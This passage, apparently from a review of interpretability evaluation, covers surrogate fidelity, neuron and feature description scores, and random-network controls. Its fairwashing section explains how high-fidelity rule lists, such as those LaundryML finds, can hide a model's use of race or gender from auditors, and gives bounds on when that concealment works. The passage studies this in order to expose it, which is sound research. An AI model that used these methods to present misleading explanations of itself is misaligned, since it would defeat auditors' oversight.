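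Lakkaraju and Bastani showed the opposite error. They used data on about 32,000 US defendants to build a bail classifier that took race and gender into account, and then fitted three sets of rules to its decisions. They gave 41 law students either the classifier or one of the rule sets, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
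|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and criminal record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with criminal record only | 98.2% | 88% |

"Criminal record" means earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the participants had said a model should consider. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the effect is very large. The researchers saw it even though they had warned participants that the explanations were correlational. The problem was almost invisible in the fidelity scores, since the difference between 98.9% and 98.2% is fewer than 60 people on a test set of about 8,000 defendants.

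Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out when such concealment is possible. Suppose that:

- the best unrestricted rule disagrees with the model on a share d of inputs
- the best model of any complexity that avoids the forbidden features disagrees with the original on a share r
- avoiding those features costs a rule that imitates this second model an extra share a.

Disagreements can at most add up along this chain, so some acceptable-looking rule disagrees with the original model on at most

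d + 2r + a

If d is 2%, r is 1% and a is zero, someone can hide the forbidden features and still report at least 96% fidelity. The important quantity is r, which is small whenever the permitted features together predict the forbidden ones.

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named the practice of promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. The paper's program, LaundryML, searches for lists of rules that closely match an unfair model's decisions but look fairer by a chosen measure. It found such lists for models trained on real data.

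A rule can have high fidelity to a model and still hide a gap in the model's approval rates between groups. Suppose a model approves 540 of 900 majority applicants (60%) and 40 of 100 minority applicants (40%). A rule approves the same people plus 20 more from the minority. It agrees with the model on 980 of 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 98%, but it approves 60% of both groups. In general, if a rule disagrees with a model on 2% of all applicants, its approval rate for a group that makes up a tenth of them can differ from the model's by as much as 20 percentage points.

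In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that explanations making an unfair model look fair also work for people outside the group used to create them, so testing on new cases would not expose them. These explanations can also transfer to other models. The researchers propose finding the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity explanations instead of examining one. If some look fair and others very unfair, an auditor can learn little about fairness from an explanation's high fidelity.

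Reporting fidelity separately for each group would expose the flaw in the arithmetic example's rule, which matches the model on only 80% of the minority. Letting people ask their own questions is another safeguard. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more participants a tool that explained the classifier on request, including how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the classifier. Six people are too few to establish much, but the approach makes sense because it takes the choice of features away from whoever wrote the explanation.

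### What the surrogate leaves out

A surrogate with high fidelity can also omit the part of a model that makes it worth using. Eshbaugh measures how well a linear surrogate g matches a network that outputs numbers, and calls the result the linearity score:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

It is 1 if the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, and close to 0 if the best linear surrogate does no better than always giving the network's average output. For a network that predicted medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92. These are the shares of variance in the real costs that each model explained:

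| Model | R² on real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate accounts for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. But the reason to prefer the network over a linear model is the improvement from 0.78 to 0.87, and no linear surrogate can show where that improvement comes from.

The surrogate's 0.67 is surprisingly low. A linear fit to the network can differ from a linear fit to the costs only because of network errors that are linear in the inputs. If all the figures came from the same population, correcting those errors would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems implausibly high. Differences between the training and test samples may explain part of the gap.

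Eshbaugh's second example uses Californian house prices. The network was trained on areas in the middle 80% of incomes, and λ was about 0.65 both there and in the richest 10%. The surrogate predicted real prices much worse than the network in the middle range, but better in the richest areas, where the network did badly because it had not been trained on such incomes. Fidelity did not reflect this difference because it does not take real prices into account.

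### Agreeing on the answer but not on the evidence

Some researchers can't inspect the internals of a commercial language model, so they study a ready-made open model as a surrogate and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether findings carry over between models, using eleven models from four families. For each question, they recorded how strongly a model favoured one answer over the other. Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the preference changed. The size of the change is the sentence's attribution, which indicates how much the model relied on that sentence.

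On 3,270 true-or-false questions, the median squared correlation between two models was 0.718 for their preferences but 0.451 for their attributions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the figure for attributions fell to 0.168. Across all their tests, predictions agreed more closely than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons between models.

Much of the gap between the models' agreement on preferences and their agreement on attributions arises because the models tend to be right, which raises the correlation between their preferences, as it did for Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o. It doesn't raise the correlation between their attributions in the same way, because each attribution is a difference between two preferences on the same question. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that models agree on answers for different reasons. Among questions whose answer was "true",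 the median correlation was 0.498 for preferences and 0.428 for attributions. Among those whose answer was "false", the medians were 0.407 and 0.429. Within each group, agreement was at most moderate on either measure.

An open model can still be useful for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the other questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when it would pick the right sentence.

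### Rules built from a model's activations

J-Miner, the system by Gao and colleagues, takes its variables from inside the model, whereas the surrogates described so far use the model's inputs. It translates a text classifier's activations into scores for every word in the vocabulary and keeps the three highest-scoring words at each layer and position it inspects. Each word becomes a yes-or-no variable recording whether it was kept anywhere in the text. J-Miner ranks these variables by how much their occurrence differs between the classifier's two outputs, takes the top few, and fits a weighted sum of them to the classifier's predictions.

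Averaged over six tasks, rules using one variable matched 76.7% of the classifier's decisions, rules using two matched 81.1%, and rules using 16 matched 88.8%. With 16 variables, the match ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. By comparison, rules using 16 words from the text matched 71.7% on average, and always giving the classifier's more common output would match between 50.0% and 57.2%, depending on the task. The variables also do more than detect keywords, since in about 90% of cases where one was active, its word did not appear in the text. In one toxic comment, for instance, the variable for "hate" was active at the words "dark" and "shameless".

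Gao and colleagues tested how much the rules depended on the classifier's predictions by keeping the same variables but refitting the weights to the correct labels. Fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%, and the refitted rules reproduced 63.7% of the classifier's errors, compared with 66.2% for the original rules. Fitting the weights to the classifier's predictions instead of the labels therefore made very little difference. The refitted rules still contain information about the classifier, because their variables come from its activations and J-Miner chose them using its predictions. That is probably why they reproduce so many of its errors.

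Gao and colleagues also tested the rules by editing the texts. They found the variable that contributed most to a rule's output, deleted the words where it was active, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. It did in about 61% of cases, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of random words. This is evidence that the rules identify words that matter to the classifier, although the effect is modest and deleting a word can change several variables at once.

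They also trained a small text reader to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the rules could run without the classifier. Fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, even though the reader got all 16 variables right on only 18.4% of texts. When they also trained the reader to predict the classifier's output, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the reader predicted the variables less accurately. The version with the highest fidelity therefore gave a worse account of what was active inside the classifier.

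### Explanations in words

A sentence such as "the model mostly looks at the postcode" has no fidelity until somebody uses it to produce outputs. In an early study of language models as explainers, Kroeger and colleagues (2023) gave the models examples of a classifier's inputs and outputs and asked which features mattered most. A ranking of features can't be run and compared with the classifier either.

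Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, close this gap by rebuilding the model from its explanation. Their target models are formulas that a search program has fitted to data. One copy of Llama 3 8B sees the formula and describes it in words. A second copy sees only the description and writes down the formula it implies. A program then evaluates both formulas on 200 random inputs and finds the largest difference:

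δ = max |g(x) − f(x)|

The explanation passes if δ is at most 2% of the outcome's standard deviation. If it fails, the first copy tries again with more detail, up to five levels.

Of 250 runs, 84.0% passed, most of them at the first or second level. The test distinguishes describing the model from describing the data. On one dataset the fitted formulas explained only 12% to 30% of the variance, so they described the data poorly, yet 90% of the explanations of them passed. Using the largest difference is also stricter than using an average, because one bad input is enough to fail. If the program draws each variable independently, the test will also catch an explanation that swaps two features that coincide in the data.

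The test is less demanding in other ways. The explainer is given the formula, so it doesn't have to discover it and can copy it into the description. When the second copy gets the formula wrong, it may receive a correction prompt that gives the size of the error, so a pass may not depend on the description alone. A failure is also ambiguous, because the second copy may have misread a good description. The test would be much harder to apply to a neural network, which has no short formula to recover.

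In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) checked explanations in several layers. Their target model estimates how much an advanced maths course would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college. They split each estimate into a baseline, contributions from the student's characteristics and a remainder, and had a large language model write this up. They then trained a smaller language model, with about two billion parameters, on the results. The smaller model writes an estimate, a breakdown and a recommendation from a student's characteristics alone.

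The first layer of the audit checks that the numbers add up and that the text matches the breakdown. The second checks whether the explanation cites the characteristics that matter in the target model, and the third checks whether the recommendations agree. The last checks for students who are advised to take the course even though it would harm them.

On 1,834 students, 98.8% of the explanations passed the first layer. The most important characteristic matched the target model's for 80.6% of students, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.71. The small model advised all 1,834 students to take the course, including the 34 the target model advised not to take it. Its recommendations still agreed with the target's 98.1% of the time because the target recommended the course to nearly everyone.

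The first layer compares the text with a breakdown that the small model itself wrote, so it can only detect inconsistency between the two. Pan and colleagues confirmed this with simulated students, for whom they knew the true effects. About 99.8% of explanations passed whether the small model had learned from the true effects or from a noisy estimator.

In the noisy case, the small model's estimates correlated with the true effects at about 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the estimator it was imitating. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the breakdown and the training, which average out some of the estimator's noise. This helps a student who wants advice, but it hides some of the estimator's errors from anyone auditing it.

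## Scoring descriptions of neurons and features

Evaluators can also check a description of a single neuron or feature, such as "northern postcodes", against the unit's recorded activations. This check does not use the labels in the data. The score measures a kind of fidelity, but only for that unit and on the texts the evaluators sampled.

### From activating texts to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability*. The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and found the 20 that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 read those texts, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, predicting the neuron's activation on each token of some text from only the explanation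 and the text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation scoring at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's shorter account of the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published under the same title.

Researchers now mostly apply the procedure to features from sparse autoencoders. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded activations over ten million tokens of web text. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe each feature from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked. They estimated that describing a million features would cost $200. Scoring the descriptions costs much more, so they also looked for cheaper scoring methods.

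### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Let aₜ be the unit's actual activation on token t and pₜ the simulator's prediction, with ā and p̄ their averages over all sampled tokens. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[ Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (pₜ − p̄)² ]

Here is a made-up unit in the loan classifier, on six tokens of an application:

| | Postcode | N7 | , | salary | £60,000 | . |
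|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Predicted from "northern postcodes" | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "high income" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Every row averages 2. For "northern postcodes", the products of the deviations add up to 58. The squared deviations add up to 50 for the actual activations and 80 for the predictions, so the score is 58 / √4,000, or about 0.92. For "high income", the products add up to 6 and the score is about 0.09. Doubling all the predictions would change neither score, because correlation measures how well the pattern of predictions matches the pattern of activations, regardless of scale.

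Paulo and colleagues proposed two simpler tests. In detection, a language model reads the description and a whole passage, and judges whether the unit is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the language model judges whether those tokens fit the description. Evaluators often score both by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

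A judge that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.5. With Llama 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation.

Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and don't seem to be worse. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 descriptions against passages, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. But the tests measure different things. A description that names the right tokens but omits the context they must appear in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

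### Describing a correlate

Suppose an explainer gives the label "high income" to the unit that activates only on northern postcodes. On the bank's 100 records, a judge using this label would correctly predict that the unit is active on 45 of the 50 northern applications and inactive on 45 of the 50 southern ones. The label would have a balanced accuracy of 0.90 even though it is wrong.

The score depends heavily on the choice of inactive passages. If they all came from the five southern borrowers with high incomes, the judge would accept every one and the score would drop to 0.45. Evaluators usually draw inactive passages at random, and random passages seldom contain the correlate without what the unit responds to.

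Simulation would expose this mistake, because the salary and the postcode are different tokens. It would not expose "postcodes in expensive areas" as wrong if every northern postcode in the sample were expensive. OpenAI warns that even high-scoring explanations may fail on unfamiliar text because they are "simply describing a correlation".

### Describing only the strongest examples

Bills and colleagues wrote their explanations from the texts with the highest activations, and many of their scores came from a mix of these and random texts. Selecting texts this way is practical because most units are rarely active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on 0.01% of tokens. If its active tokens were scattered independently, a random sample of 100 passages of 32 tokens would contain none of them about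 73% of the time, and no description could then be tested.

But adding the strongest examples can hide part of what the unit does. If the feature responds more strongly to Socrates, the top texts may all be about him, and the description "Socrates" will fit both the texts used to write it and those used to score it.

Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions on ten levels of activation, from weakest to strongest. Descriptions written from the top examples were specific and good at ruling out inactive passages, but they missed many passages where the feature was weakly active. Sampling examples from all levels helped descriptions cover these weaker passages, though it sometimes made them too vague to be useful. Scoring only on the top examples would not have shown this difference.

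Averaging over features can also hide failures. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features accounting for the largest share of activation were systematically harder to interpret. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active of its thousands of features supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, but an average that counts every feature equally gives these ten almost no weight.

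### Changing the texts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a description of a neuron can depend on the texts used. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Those from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with the dates of historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the neurons the researchers examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

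They then repeated the exercise with random directions in activation space. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets chosen using a neuron, 82% of those chosen using a random direction, and 14% of those chosen at random. So a clear pattern in the top examples was no evidence that the neuron was a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close together and share a theme. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. Testing a description on a second collection can therefore show that it fits only the first. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this does not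 establish whether the model uses the direction.

A high score can also come from adjusting the direction to fit the explanation. Bills and colleagues started from random directions, wrote an explanation for each, changed the direction to raise the score, and repeated these steps. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average in a layer where the neurons averaged 0.147. This is good evidence that the layer contains information people can describe, but much weaker evidence that the network uses those directions as units.

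Scores for modern features are also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability by the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the score says little about which feature it belongs to. These are their results for Apertus-8B:

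| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Rewording an explanation hardly changes its simulation and detection scores, as it should, but drawing new examples from the same collection almost completely changes how the features rank. Some sensitivity to the collection is legitimate, because a feature for programming code should behave differently on Wikipedia. That can't explain why van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between two general collections of web text. Low values could partly reflect a lack of real differences between the features, since the measure compares those differences with the variation between repeated scores of the same feature.

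Average scores changed much less, which may be why Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of text collection made little difference overall. An average is not much help to an auditor who needs to know whether a particular feature represents northern postcodes. Averages also don't rank autoencoders reliably. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the autoencoder's design explained less of the variation in scores than the evaluators' choices did.

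### Which scores notice a wrong description

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves. They give the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of pets, for which two wrong descriptions each get a perfect score on one measure. "Animal" gets perfect recall, the share of active inputs that a description covers, and "dog" gets perfect precision, the share of covered inputs that are active.

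Their two tests turn this example into a general check. They start with a list of the inputs that contain the concept a neuron responds to. In the missing-labels test, they delete half of the entries at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound measure should give both altered lists a lower score. They ran the tests on neurons from vision and language models and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001:

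| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Pearson correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of 18 measures passed both tests, including the versions with idealised neurons. These were Pearson correlation, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Pearson correlation failed when top-activating inputs made up half of the sample, and Bills and colleagues obtained many of their scores from samples of this kind.

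The failures mostly come from units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 passages, and a description covers those 10 and 10 others. Half of the passages it covers are false positives, but its balanced accuracy is 0.9995 because it correctly excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive passages. A detection test with 100 random inactive passages would have about a 10% chance of including any of the 10 false positives.

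Some evaluators work in the other direction. They ask a language model to write texts that fit the description, then check whether those texts activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this favours descriptions that are too narrow. For a neuron that responds to pets, the description "dog" would score well because every picture or text generated from it would activate the neuron. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses both kinds of test, which makes sense because the two have opposite biases.

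Oikarinen and colleagues also checked the measures on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Pearson correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, averaging 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The version with top and random inputs scored 0.66. They present their two tests as necessary conditions, so a measure that passes can still fail in other ways. For instance, Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that simple rules that ignore the description can score highly on common test sets.

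### What a unit does to the output

A description can be correct about when a unit is active without explaining what the unit does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might count sentences.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, base descriptions on a feature's effects. One of their methods, VocabProj, uses the matrix W with which the model turns its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It applies this matrix to the feature's own direction v, after the model's usual rescaling:

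w = W · LayerNorm(v)

The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the smallest to those that it suppresses most. An explainer receives both sets of tokens and describes them. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts, sets the feature to a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

One feature is mostly active in texts about business and competition, but it promotes words about war. Together, these seemingly contradictory descriptions show that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

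They scored each description twice. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model being studied wrote some text, did the same for two random features, and asked a judge which of the three sets of text matched the description. A judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

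Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj. VocabProj usually did better on the output test. For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, it scored 56.5%, compared with 49.2% for activating texts. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally improved both results. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, they judged 41% similar and 13% unrelated. In the rest, one description was more general than the other or the two described complementary aspects of the feature.

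Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well a feature's description scored on fuzzing and how well another description predicted the feature's effects. A feature whose description scores low on the usual tests may therefore just be easier to describe by its effects than by what activates it.

VocabProj needs no sample of text, so it avoids the dataset problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used it to study "dead" features, which no text in a large public collection had activated. Prompts based on the output descriptions activated 62% of the dead features found in the activations passed from layer to layer, and 9% of those found in the output of the neuron layers. This shows that many of the features weren't dead, but it isn't a strict test of the descriptions, because the researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, many of them random combinations of tokens.

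Output descriptions also have limits. They can only use tokens in the model's vocabulary, so they suit a feature for war better than one that tracks position in a sentence. VocabProj measures only a feature's direct contribution to the output and leaves out what later layers do with it, which may be why it does worse on features from early layers. TokenChange runs the later layers, but forcing a feature to a high value can put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces.

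### Units with several meanings

A low score is hard to interpret because the problem may lie in the description or in the unit. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps researchers tell which. It compares descriptions from three explainers using three scores, and a person then inspects selected features. The problem lies in the explainer if the activating texts share a topic or spelling pattern that the descriptions omit, and in the feature if the texts have nothing in common. Some problems appear only when two features are compared, for example when each responds to an arbitrary half of the same mathematical vocabulary. Kim and colleagues treat agreement between explainers as a sign of reliability but caution that it may reflect shared biases.

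When a unit responds to several unrelated things, no short phrase will describe it well. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore produces several descriptions for each neuron. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and proposes every pattern it can find. It then splits these proposals into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol # in comments". A program groups conditions with similar wording and picks one from each group. GPT-4o revises each of these for up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight candidates, and a simulator selects the one with the highest correlation.

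The revision raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the average rose from 0.517 to 0.619. The loop resembles RashomonLLM's loop for revising rules, but it has a better target because the neuron's activations come from the model being explained. The revised description can still name something that only correlates with what activates the neuron, since each round rewards only better prediction on the sampled texts.

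Liu and colleagues report about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in the other two models. These figures count groups of similar sentences written by GPT-4o, so they may not match the number of things that activate a neuron. One Llama neuron received three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. Each description includes the one before it, so they look more like guesses at how broad one meaning is than three separate meanings.

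## Controls that take away the trained model or the explanation

A description can score well because of what the model learned, but also because of regularities in the text or how evaluators built the test. To help separate these causes, researchers run a null control, in which they repeat the evaluation with one component removed and see how much of the score remains. A score is evidence for a claim only if it would probably have been lower had the claim been false. If descriptions score 0.8 for a trained network and 0.8 for one that has learned nothing, the score is no evidence that the descriptions capture anything the trained network learned.

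Researchers can remove the trained model by replacing its weights with random numbers. They can also remove the explanation by hiding it from the scorer or swapping it for another unit's explanation.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of control for saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. The researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and redrew the map at each step.

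A model's gradient measures how sensitive its output is to each input. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so a map based on the gradient changes whenever the weights do. In real image classifiers, randomizing the weights did change plain gradient maps, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map.

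In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. An explanation of how images relate to their labels should look very different for this network, but some saliency maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

An edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model, produced images much like the maps from the methods that failed. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird", so people who judged the maps by eye could easily miss the problem.

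### Trained and random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to descriptions of features. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the normal model and of four altered versions. The versions differ in their embeddings, which are the vectors that a transformer assigns to tokens before the first layer, and in their other weights:

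| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | Random, same mean and variance as the learned ones | Random, same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | Learned | Random, same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

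In the noise control, the same word gets a different vector each time, so nothing in the network can respond to it consistently.

The researchers drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature and then, in the fuzzing test, judged whether marked tokens fit a description. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

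For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. Detection gave similar results. Training the autoencoders on more data did not change the pattern at the model sizes where Heap and colleagues tried it. In the one-billion-parameter model, even tiny autoencoders that reconstructed the activations much less accurately had similar description scores.

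Features from the random networks show how this can happen. One feature in an untrained network was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes, coaches or medical equipment. Another was active on "papers". In a re-randomised network, a feature was active on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark".

Even a random network gives each token its own vector, and its layers turn that vector into a fairly distinctive activation. If the bank's loan classifier had random weights, the token "N7" would still produce a recognisable activation wherever it occurred. An autoencoder could find a direction for it, and the description "the postcode N7" would score very well, although the classifier had not been trained on any loan data.

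### Where training makes a difference

The scores of trained and random networks do not always overlap. Random networks the size of the smallest Pythia model had relatively low scores, and the gap between them and the trained networks narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which the scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

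Chess gives a clearer contrast. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The lists never state where the pieces stand, but a program can work it out. The researchers could therefore compare the features with 768 facts about a chessboard, such as "there is a knight on f3". Their coverage score is

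coverage = average over facts of the highest F1 that any one feature reaches

According to Heap and colleagues, autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because most concepts in language occur rarely, which suits an autoencoder that looks for rarely active directions, while a useful chess concept may occur often. The difference in scoring may also matter. An auto-interpretability score accepts any description that fits, but coverage compares features with facts that the researchers chose in advance, and a feature for a single token will seldom match one of them.

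*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split when it compared the trained one-billion-parameter Pythia with its step-0 version. Description scores, measured here by detection, were only slightly higher for the trained model. The trained model did much better on sparse probing, which picks the feature that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as a profession, and measures how accurately that feature sorts new texts. It also did much better when the researchers tried to remove a bias from a classifier by deleting a few features, such as the gender features of a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses.

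Part of this advantage comes from the network rather than the features. A classifier given all the activations was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so a random network keeps much of the information in its input but makes it harder to extract. The random model scored higher on another measure of how well features separate concepts, although Karvonen and colleagues caution that the measure was not designed for comparing different models.

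Heap and colleagues found a simple statistic that does separate the two. For each feature, they took its strongest examples and calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. With base-2 logarithms, a feature active only on "trainers" has an entropy H of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks it was usually lower and did not rise in this way, which suggests that their features still responded to only one or a few tokens in later layers.

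Only the trained network had features with both high entropy and high description scores, meaning that one description correctly predicted activity on many different tokens. In the random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, because the noise control had the highest entropy and its descriptions were nearly worthless. An auditor looking for learned concepts could start with the features that are high on both, and computing entropy takes almost no extra work once the activations are available.

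### What a random network computes

Heap and colleagues raise an objection to the obvious reading of their result. A random network still computes something, and the autoencoder may be describing that computation correctly.

They illustrate this with a simplified model of the input. Suppose a token's vector x is a sum of a few feature directions, so that x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

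Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse pattern z the same, so an autoencoder that could find z before the layer may well find it afterwards. Real layers do more than multiply, so the researchers also passed word vectors through small random networks. The outputs were easier to represent with a few features than the inputs, which suggests that random networks may even add sparse structure. The researchers leave open whether preserving or adding this structure explains the results for whole transformers.

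On this view, "active on the word 'trainers'" is a true description of a unit in a random network, and its high score is justified. But it would be a mistake to infer from the score that training produced the unit. Adebayo and colleagues similarly allow that a saliency map that doesn't depend on a network's weights may still reflect the network's architecture, and so may be useful to someone who needs only that information.

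The bank's auditor wants to know what the classifier learned from the loan records, but if a feature for "N7" would exist in an untrained classifier, finding it in the trained one shows only that the classifier can tell this token from others. Heap and colleagues leave open whether autoencoders find more than this in trained networks, but they argue that a high average score can't show that they do.

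### Random directions in a trained model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when and how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. The researchers made three restricted versions. The first had fixed random directions. The second could move its directions only a limited distance from random starting points. The third had fixed random encoder weights and could learn only its thresholds and decoder.

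These results are for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Editing measures how well changing the features alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
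| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

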